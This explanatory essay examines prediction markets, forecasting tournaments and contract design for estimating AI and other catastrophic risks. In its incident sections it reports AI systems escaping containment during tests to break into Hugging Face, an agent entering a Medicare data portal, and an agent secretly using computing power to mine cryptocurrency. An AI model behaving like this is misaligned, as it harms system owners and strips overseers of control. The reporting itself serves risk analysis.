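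Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a similar premium in the stock market. Investors who fear that AI will take away their income pay extra for shares in AI companies, which would gain if that happened. The model doesn't measure the size of the premium. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface. The premium in today's event contracts is probably small, since most people trade them for profit or fun, but it could grow if companies started using the contracts as insurance.

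### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson proposes trading tickets to a shelter, which would stay valuable until very close to the end of the world. The shelter might be a mine stocked with years of food and power. Each ticket would admit its holder on a particular date, and people could trade tickets years ahead.

Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates and people's wealth. To correct for this, Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* adds a matching resort near each refuge, equally basic but with little protection. The number of resort tickets people will give up for one refuge ticket then shows how much they fear a disaster.

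Suppose a resort ticket costs $500 and a refuge ticket costs three times as much. The extra $1,000 implies a 0.1% chance of a disaster during the stay if buyers value being in the refuge during a disaster at $1 million, but only 0.01% if they value it at $10 million. The price ratio is therefore better at showing whether the danger has risen than how large it is.

Hanson is most interested in tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, such as a program to cool the climate. If refuge tickets trade for fewer resort tickets with the program than without it, traders probably think the program makes a disaster less likely. Tickets to stronger and weaker refuges could also show how severe a disaster traders expect.

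*Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that refuge tickets help only if shelters offer protection, the holder has time to reach one, and the people in charge still honor tickets. Hanson replies that tickets need only a substantial chance of being honored, and that doubts about this would distort a comparison of two policies only if tickets were less likely to be honored under one of them. Cost may be a smaller obstacle. Hanson estimates that a $2 million shelter could support 36 people for four years, though a market for 36 shelter places would have very few traders.

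*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* objects that the market does little to correct complacency, because people who overestimate the risk keep losing money on tickets they never need, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Traders could still profit before a disaster by buying tickets early and selling them once others became worried, but only if the danger became visible in time.

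### Loans and interest rates

Someone who expects the world to end can get paid in advance by borrowing. A commenter on Overcoming Bias notes that a lender whose loan is due after the supposed doomsday is betting that the world will survive. If the normal interest rate is 4%, a rate of about 4.5% on a ten-year loan would seem fair to a borrower who sees a 5% chance of extinction, and so of never having to repay, within that time. The lender also risks ordinary default, especially if the borrower plans to spend everything.

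Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this reasoning to whole economies. If people expect to die soon, they have less reason to save. If they expect AI to make them much richer, they also have less reason to save, because extra money will matter less later. Lenders must then offer higher interest to attract savings. In the simplest version, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

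$$r=\rho+\frac{g}{\sigma},$$

where *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *σ* is people's willingness to shift spending between years, and *ρ* is their impatience, including any yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as their definition of a beneficial AI transformation, gives 31%. Their data from inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries support the link between expected growth and long-term rates.

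Interest rates have a much longer record than AI contracts, and investors stake far more money on them. But expecting either extinction or rapid growth would raise rates, so investors' expectations couldn't be identified from a high rate alone. A small risk wouldn't be visible either. If AIRO's 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 were entirely a chance of extinction, it would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the interest rate, and ordinary economic news moves bond yields by more than that.

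In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. The economist Caleb Maresca has since shown that transformative AI could itself lower rates. In his model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues' equations also allow rates to fall, because people who fear becoming poor save more, even if average incomes will rise. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise. Until economists agree on the direction, low bond yields are weak evidence that investors expect no catastrophe.

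### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Organizers of a scored panel can use reciprocal scoring to pay forecasters long before a disaster. They ask each forecaster to predict the answer of another skilled group and reward the closest predictions, so payment doesn't have to wait until 2100. If the other group is trying to be accurate, predicting its answer should take much of the same research as predicting the event. A forecaster who finds strong evidence can expect the other group to find it too.

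The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 tournament on existential risk, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. In a review of the results written with the Institute, Hadshar reports that participants who predicted others' forecasts more accurately tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, but the median among the top-scoring fifth of experts was 3%.

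That top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may already know each other's views. Hadshar says there is evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make better short-range forecasts, but it is unclear whether this holds for forecasts decades ahead.

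Srinivasan, Karger and Chen designed a self-resolving market on a similar principle. Traders change the probability one at a time, and after each change there is some chance that the market closes. The final probability is used in place of the outcome, because the last trader has seen all the earlier forecasts and so should be the best informed. Most traders earn money if they moved the probability closer to the final one, while the last few get a flat fee.

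If the final probability is *f*, a trader who moved the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ earns

$$b\left[f\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-f)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right],$$

which is the payment from Hanson's market maker averaged over the two outcomes. With *b* at $1,000, moving the price from 2% to 5% earns about $7 if the market closes at 4%, and loses about $12 if it closes at 2%.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that each trader does best by being honest if everyone else is. But if traders expect everyone else to repeat a conventional figure, repeating it is the safest choice. A lone forecaster with good evidence of danger would lose money unless later traders found that evidence convincing. Under ordinary rules, that forecaster would win if the disaster happened and the exchange survived.

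### Estimating large disasters from small ones

Exchanges can settle contracts on smaller disasters normally, and traders who underestimate the risk of these disasters will lose money fairly often. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* therefore suggests markets on events such as nuclear accidents, laboratory accidents and wars involving nuclear powers. A severity ladder extends this idea with a series of contracts on the same kind of disaster, each with a higher threshold for deaths or damage. AIRO's thresholds for smaller harms have a similar structure.

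To get from small disasters to large ones, forecasters need to know how quickly the risk falls as severity rises. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, uses a power law, in which the chance of a disaster with severity *S* above some level *s* is

$$P(S>s)=k\,s^{-\alpha}.$$

The constant *k* reflects how common the disasters are, and a lower *α* means large ones are less rare compared with small ones. The table uses the values of *α* that Hanson collected for deaths. It assumes a market estimate of a 5% chance of a disaster above some death toll, and shows the resulting chance of one above 100 times that toll.

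| Type of disaster | *α* | Chance of exceeding 100 times the death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics of measles or whooping cough | 0.26 | 1.5% |
| Wars | 0.41 | 0.8% |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 0.3% |
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 0.008% |

The same 5% leads to answers that differ by a factor of almost 200, depending on the choice of *α*. Hanson warns that the data include no events that killed most of humanity, and that researchers dispute whether power laws are the right model. Estimating *α* is even harder for AI, because there is no long record of deadly AI disasters.

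Prices on the upper steps of a ladder also can't be used to check the calculation, because the chance of collecting a useful payout shrinks as disasters get larger. Prices on the worst disasters would therefore be too low even if traders judged every risk correctly.

### How Polymarket's voters settle a dispute

Even when everyone survives and the money is safe, someone must decide whether the event happened. On Polymarket, holders of the UMA token decide disputed cases. They discuss the evidence on the chat service Discord and then vote, and those with more tokens have more voting weight. UMA penalizes those who vote with the minority. The penalty is meant to encourage correct rulings, but it gives voters an incentive to predict what others will say, as reciprocal scoring does.

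Unlike forecasters in a tournament, UMA's voters can bet on the contract they are judging. A Wall Street Journal analysis that Mint carried in May 2026 linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the previous year, at least one voter had money at stake. The ten largest token holders cast more than half the votes in most disputes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost money. One voter who bets on disputed contracts argued that people without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

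By then, there had already been more than 1,150 disputes in 2026, more than in all of 2025. Only a tiny share of contracts are disputed, but they included several of the largest contracts on the Iran war.

### US forces in Iran

Polymarket had a $269 million contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30, 2026. On April 3, Iran shot down a US fighter jet, and special forces went in to rescue the crew. The contract's rule, given in Struct's *US forces enter Iran by April 30*, excluded pilots who were shot down but counted special forces who deliberately entered on land, even for humanitarian purposes. Traders disputed the Yes ruling twice before UMA's voters confirmed it, according to The Week's *Amid US-Iran stalemate, $269 million question divides Polymarket* (2026). Jan Czarnocki, a lawyer who had bet on No, objected that the contract was supposed to measure the odds of "serious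 military intervention".

Traders appear to have correctly expected the vote to resolve the contract Yes. The last trades on Struct were at 99.9 cents for Yes and 0.1 cents for No, and an AI-written market summary from April 5, *$134M Ground Entry Contract in Disputed Final Review After Rescue Mission*, also lists Yes at 99.9%. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that the price had fallen to near zero before the contract resolved Yes, but that appears to be the price of No shares.

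Traders thus predicted the ruling correctly, and the ruling fits the written rule. A reader who was using the price to watch for an invasion would still have received a false alarm. This problem is especially serious for rare events. Suppose an invasion has a 2% chance and would settle the contract as Yes 95% of the time. If there is also a 3% chance that something smaller will count when no invasion happens, the correct price is

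$$0.02\times0.95+0.98\times0.03\approx 4.8\text{ cents}.$$

More than half of that price has nothing to do with an invasion.

### Disasters discovered after the deadline

A contract can also resolve No when the event did happen. Polymarket had a contract on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 but did not disclose the sale until June 1. In a note added to the contract, Polymarket wrote that confirmation after the deadline "does not qualify" (Protos, *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*, 2026). The Yes price fell below 1 cent during the dispute (Crypto Valley Journal, *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, 2026), and UMA's voters settled on No.

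Late discovery would be a bigger problem for contracts on AI incidents or laboratory leaks, which may take months to come to light. If half of such incidents become public only after the deadline, a contract that counts only those made public by the deadline should trade at about half the true probability. Exchanges could reduce the problem by waiting a year after the deadline for evidence, but traders' money would be tied up for longer.

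Some disputes are about the meaning of a single word. In June 2026 traders argued over whether an interim agreement between the US and Iran was a "permanent" peace deal. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* describes them arguing over contract language and official paperwork instead of the event. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* reports that Trump called the agreement a memorandum of understanding and threatened to resume bombing if he didn't like it. Because trading can continue during a dispute, the price then mainly reflects how people expect the voters to rule.

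### Kalshi's contract on Iran's supreme leader

Kalshi rules on its own contracts instead of leaving decisions to anonymous voters, but its rulings can still be disputed. It halted its contract on Iran's supreme leader after Ali Khamenei died early in the Iran war. Defector's *Polymarket Apologizes For Taking Bets On American Pilots Downed Over Iran* describes the legal trouble that followed over whether Kalshi should pay people who had bet on his death. Exchanges have good reason not to reward bets on a killing, but if a contract on a leader's removal doesn't pay in full when the leader dies, its price will leave out much of the risk that a government or company wants to know about.

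Polymarket and Kalshi can rule differently on the same event. When traders argued over whether Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a "performance", Polymarket ruled that it was and Kalshi essentially gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). Their prices on a war may therefore differ because of different rules or expected rulings, even if traders on both platforms agree on the risk.

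Polymarket has started to reduce its dependence on UMA. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that new contracts will be able to use other sources, including Chainlink, a service that supplies outside data to blockchains. A data feed could settle a contract on an earthquake's magnitude within minutes, but someone would still have to decide whether a rescue raid counts as entering a country.

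## How well have forecasters judged AI risks and incidents?

No one can yet score a forecast that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, but the same forecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenues and smaller accidents, and many of those predictions can now be checked. Most of the forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, so their estimates of its dangers may also be too low.

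### Current estimates

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity in any five-year period. The experts' median forecast was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AIRO, the dashboard of forecasts by four AI models, covers nearly the same event. On September 10, its medians for those years were 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%.

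LEAP's panelists thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16% to 18% by 2031. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

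Some of LEAP's forecasts will be easier to check. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. Experts expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. By 2031, they expected losses to reach $46 billion and $70 billion in those two scenarios. But the FBI's total includes crimes committed without AI, so an accurate forecast would reveal little about how much of the damage AI had done.

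*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher estimates from a panel of 272 experts led by MIT researchers. The panel was asked in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Catastrophes included events causing more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as global democratic collapse. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments added no new safeguards. They put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%.

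These figures shouldn't be combined as if the risks were independent, because one AI-assisted biological attack could count under several of the 24 headings. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would produce at least one catastrophe 85% of the time. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

Other surveys set no deadline. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and got a median of 10%. The models' answers varied much less than the researchers' did, probably because the models were repeating what people had written. Surveys, experts or forecasters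 came up in 18% of the models' explanations.

| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (median) | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2030 / 2050 | 0.3% / 2% |
| AIRO (median) | Nearly the same | 2030 / 2050 | 0.47% / 6% |
| MIT panel (mean) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or similar harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
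| LEAP experts (median) | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| AI researchers (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 241 AI models (median) | The same | None | 10% |

### How far definitions explain the gaps

The MIT panel's 21.5% is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3% for the same year. Much of this gap could come from the definitions. LEAP's catastrophe has to kill more than 800 million people, while 1 million deaths are enough for the MIT panel's. Suppose AI disasters follow the power law that Hanson used for wars, with an exponent of 0.41. The smaller death toll would then be about 15 times as likely. The MIT figure is also a mean, and LEAP's is a median. Among the AI researchers, the mean was about three times the median, because a few people gave very high answers. Both adjustments together give

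$$0.3\%\times 800^{0.41}\times\frac{16.2}{5}\approx 15\%.$$

This calculation is rough, since nobody knows the right exponent for AI. But it shows that two groups with similar beliefs could publish numbers that differ by a factor of 50.

The groups also seem to disagree, with the MIT panel probably more worried than LEAP's experts. The MIT panel gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from one of its 24 risks alone, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 16% chance of the smaller disaster by 2031. LEAP's figure should be the higher one, because any event that kills a million people or does over $100 billion in damage would also meet its threshold for the smaller disaster. Intangible harms and the use of mean estimates may account for some of the gap.

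AIRO's estimate for 2050 is three times that of LEAP's experts, and differences in definitions can't explain the gap. AIRO's models may predict faster progress, or their estimate may reflect the events of the summer, which came after the LEAP survey.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar reports the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts.

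| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Forecasters who doubted that AI could kill everyone argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. More worried forecasters replied that there were many ways an AI could kill everyone and that it might need to succeed only once.

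The tournament's AI experts gave 5% for 2050, and LEAP's experts now give 2%. The two groups consist of different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. On four AI milestones, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. One milestone was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

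Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in green technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

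Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. Short-run accuracy was also unrelated to forecasters' views of the long-term risks, so the results can't show whose estimate for 2100 to believe.

### Why the two sides disagree

In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

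The Forecasting Research Institute found that the worried participants and the skeptics could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would think better than people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected that in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics.

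The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed to the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. No event before 2030 seemed likely to settle the disagreement. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts.

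The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would influence them more than theoretical arguments. The breaches of 2026 may be such demonstrations, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, LEAP panelist Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

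| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI would do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
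| AI researchers in December 2024: AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054 | AI appears to have solved one in September 2026 |

LEAP's experts were closer on the last question but still underestimated the pace of progress. In a survey Murphy and colleagues published in 2025, the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

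People who expected rapid progress forecast AI test scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom thought AI would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the score on FrontierMath, a math benchmark, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on one coding test but expected AI companies to earn only about half as much revenue as they did.

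The same survey included forecasts of how dangerous OpenAI would consider its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. The largest error was on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the risk that could kill the most people, though three questions are too few to prove much.

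Forecasters were better at predicting AI's effects on society. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected little change in total economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI's forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. A catastrophe depends on what people and institutions do with AI as well as on its abilities, so an error in forecasting test scores doesn't translate directly into an error in estimating deaths.

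### Are the risk estimates too low?

LEAP's experts made separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. Comparing the two sets shows how much their forecasts would change if they expected faster progress.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
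|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall forecast | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who became certain of rapid progress would raise the 2050 estimate from 2% to 5%, close to AIRO's 6%. So even a large mistake about progress would change these estimates by a factor of two or three. The change may be bigger for particular dangers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts estimated that the yearly risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic would be five times as high if language models gained certain abilities. Epoch AI cites evidence that biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much AI could help people do such work.

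The best evidence on superforecasters comes from a survey taken after the 2022 tournament. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.225%, which rose to 1% when they assumed that AI could fully replace human labor by 2070. Under the same assumption, the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. Expecting faster progress would have made superforecasters more worried, but still far less worried than the experts.

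Their record is therefore a good reason to multiply superforecasters' estimates by a small factor, but it gives little support to the worried group's estimate of 20%, which depends mainly on beliefs about what powerful AI would do.

### Questions about AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behavior or misuse causes or nearly causes harm. Incidents are common enough to test forecasters within a year or two, but few people have made forecasts about them. Most public questions about them are on Manifold and Metaculus.

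In May 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance of an incident that year causing more than $100 million in damage. Only 26 people had traded on it, betting about 3,000 units of play money in total. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce* gave a 41% chance that a leading lab would disclose the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) before 2027. An AI trader that estimated the chance at 18% had moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6% by betting just 78 units.

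Markets on larger disasters were even smaller. Eight people had traded on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which is about an AI killing at least a million people. The prices in February 2026 implied a 3% chance by 2030 and a 78% chance by 2100. In other Manifold markets, traders at one point gave an AI disaster a 56% chance of killing at least 10,000 people but only a 55% chance of killing at least 1,000. The second chance can't be lower than the first, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. A single trader could have corrected the error, but would have won only play money.

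### Did anyone foresee the breaches of 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this happened during tests of cybersecurity skills, with some safeguards reduced.

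Fourteen months earlier, Metaculus had opened a question about this kind of event, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025). It covered an AI getting into systems outside its designated environment. The median forecast was July 2028 in July 2025 and November 2028 in November 2025, so the predicted date stayed about three years away.

In November they also gave a 25% chance that it would happen by April 8, 2027. If the risk was the same every day, that implies about a one-in-eight chance by the date of the breach. Events with that probability do happen, so the breach doesn't prove them wrong. But anyone relying on the forecast would have seen the estimated risk fall in the year before the breach. Only 16 people had contributed to the forecast.

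The question's title would also fit another breach, in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal. No one seems to have written a question about AI agents and government health records.

New forecasting questions appeared after the Hugging Face breach became public. On one of them, Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation before 2027 that the AI agents had taken any of OpenAI's model weights.

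### Why incident questions are hard to write

People can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether AI was to blame. Some commentators argued that OpenAI had set up its test badly and that the models had only followed its instructions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* rejects this and describes the incident as a misaligned AI going rogue. Depending on a contract's wording, such a dispute could decide how it resolves. For example, Manifold's question about a million deaths excludes cases where the operators knew the risks and ignored them, so traders could argue for months about what a company knew.

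The facts may also come out slowly. Hugging Face announced a break-in by an AI agent before anyone outside OpenAI knew which model was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models on July 21, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) listed basic facts that were still missing, including the task the models had been given. The Australian government didn't learn of the Medicare breach until September, three months after it happened. Some incidents may never become public. Krueger's *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) describes a Chinese AI agent that secretly used computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and notes that no law required anyone to disclose it.

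Counting entries in an incident database would not solve the problem. The OECD's monitor has two entries for the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated July 21, and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dated July 22. The AI Incident Database dates the breach to July 11. A contract on the number of OECD entries would count the breach twice, and one with a July 15 deadline might resolve either way, depending on which database's date is used.

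Loss thresholds cause a less obvious problem. Many questions set one threshold for deaths and an alternative one for financial losses, and the amount of money treated as equivalent to one death differs widely between questions. The table includes a Harvard researcher's definition of a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, from Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The thresholds in that definition also appear in some laws on advanced AI.

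| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's smaller disaster | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Harvard's terrorist attack | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| One of AIRO's thresholds | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| MIT panel's catastrophe | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

An event would probably meet LEAP's definition because of deaths and the MIT panel's because of financial damage, so a reader who sees only "deaths or damage" could picture the wrong kind of disaster. Damage is also hard to measure. When the Chinese AI model DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, technology companies lost roughly $1 trillion in market value. That loss might count as an AI disaster under a carelessly written contract, though few people would call it one.

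### Rewriting a bad question

Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* stood at 89% in July 2025. Its creator promised to interpret "attempts" to cause harm liberally, so that a chatbot telling people not to install security updates would count. With a definition this loose, a hospital or regulator can't use the 89% figure to decide what to prepare for. The table contains a version of the question about one of the outcomes that LEAP's panelists most expected.

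| Part of the rule | Manifold's version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A major AI causes or attempts "significant harm" | At least 10,000 people lose electricity, water, hospital care or payment services for at least 24 hours |
| AI's role | Nobody trained the AI to cause harm | An AI system's actions led directly to the outage, and nobody had told it to disrupt the service |
| Evidence | The incident becomes public, or the creator hears of it | The service's operator, the AI's developer or a government agency confirms the AI's role in a public report |
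| Disagreement | The creator decides | A government report outranks a company's, and three named reviewers with no money at stake settle the rest |
| Dates | By 2029 | The outage starts in 2027, and the report appears by the end of 2028 |

The better version leaves out financial losses, so nobody has to estimate them or decide whether a fall in share prices counts. It also allows a year for late disclosure, which ties up traders' money for longer but would have been more than enough time for the Medicare breach to be disclosed. Human negligence doesn't disqualify an event, because patients who lose hospital care are harmed whether or not the operator was careless.

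Neither the Hugging Face breach nor the Medicare breach would have counted, since neither is known to have cut off a service. This exclusion is deliberate because a question about whether another breach will happen in 2027 would trade near 100%. Harvard Gazette reports that AI agents breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. A question about the number of organizations affected would be more useful. Deliberate attacks by people using AI would also need their own question, because the defenses against them are different.

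## Does betting on catastrophe leak secrets or create danger?

In 2003, as senators attacked the Policy Analysis Market, the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that people could manipulate a market with few traders and give the public "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". Others feared that terrorists would bet to distract attention from their real targets. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) quotes Stiglitz but replies that the market would not have offered bets on where or when terrorists would attack. That reply doesn't apply to Polymarket, which listed 63 contracts on the date of a US strike on Iran.

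*Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, supports a ban on all contracts about military matters. It argues that soldiers, contractors and officials can profit by betting on secret plans, and may reveal an operation or even change it to win their bets. In April 2026, Polymarket took bets on whether rescuers would find a missing American pilot, shot down by Iran, by a certain date. Polymarket removed the contract after Representative Seth Moulton complained. Moulton also asked it to remove 219 other bets related to war.

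Jonathan Wahlberg, writing in War on the Rocks, is more worried about governments that treat prices as signals. A state could make a bluff more convincing by placing bets that it will attack, so that insiders seem to know an attack is coming. Even without manipulation, a high price could lead both sides to expect war and act on that expectation.

These objections describe four different harms. An insider's bet can reveal a plan. An official can profit from knowledge gained on the job. A government or company can move a price to mislead the people who read it. And anyone who has bet that a disaster will happen has a reason to cause it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

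### Bets that give away a plan

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that on April 23, 2026, US prosecutors brought the country's first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. They allege that Army Master Sergeant Gannon Van Dyke made $409,881 on 13 Polymarket trades using classified information about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

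Israel had brought a similar case in February against a military reservist and a civilian, charging them with betting on the timing of Israeli strikes on Iran. The Irregular Warfare Initiative reports that the bets correctly anticipated four military developments, made $150,000 and left a trail that any adversary could have followed. Polymarket's public blockchain makes such trails easier to follow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The ultimate price of prediction markets* argues that geopolitical markets give insiders an unprecedented incentive to leak and adversaries an unusually clear view of the leaks.

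The trading before the US strike on Iran on February 28, 2026 looks like another leak. Law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir report in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the six new accounts that made about $1.2 million bought at prices as low as 10 cents. One of them, Magamyman, earned about $553,000. It made its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance.

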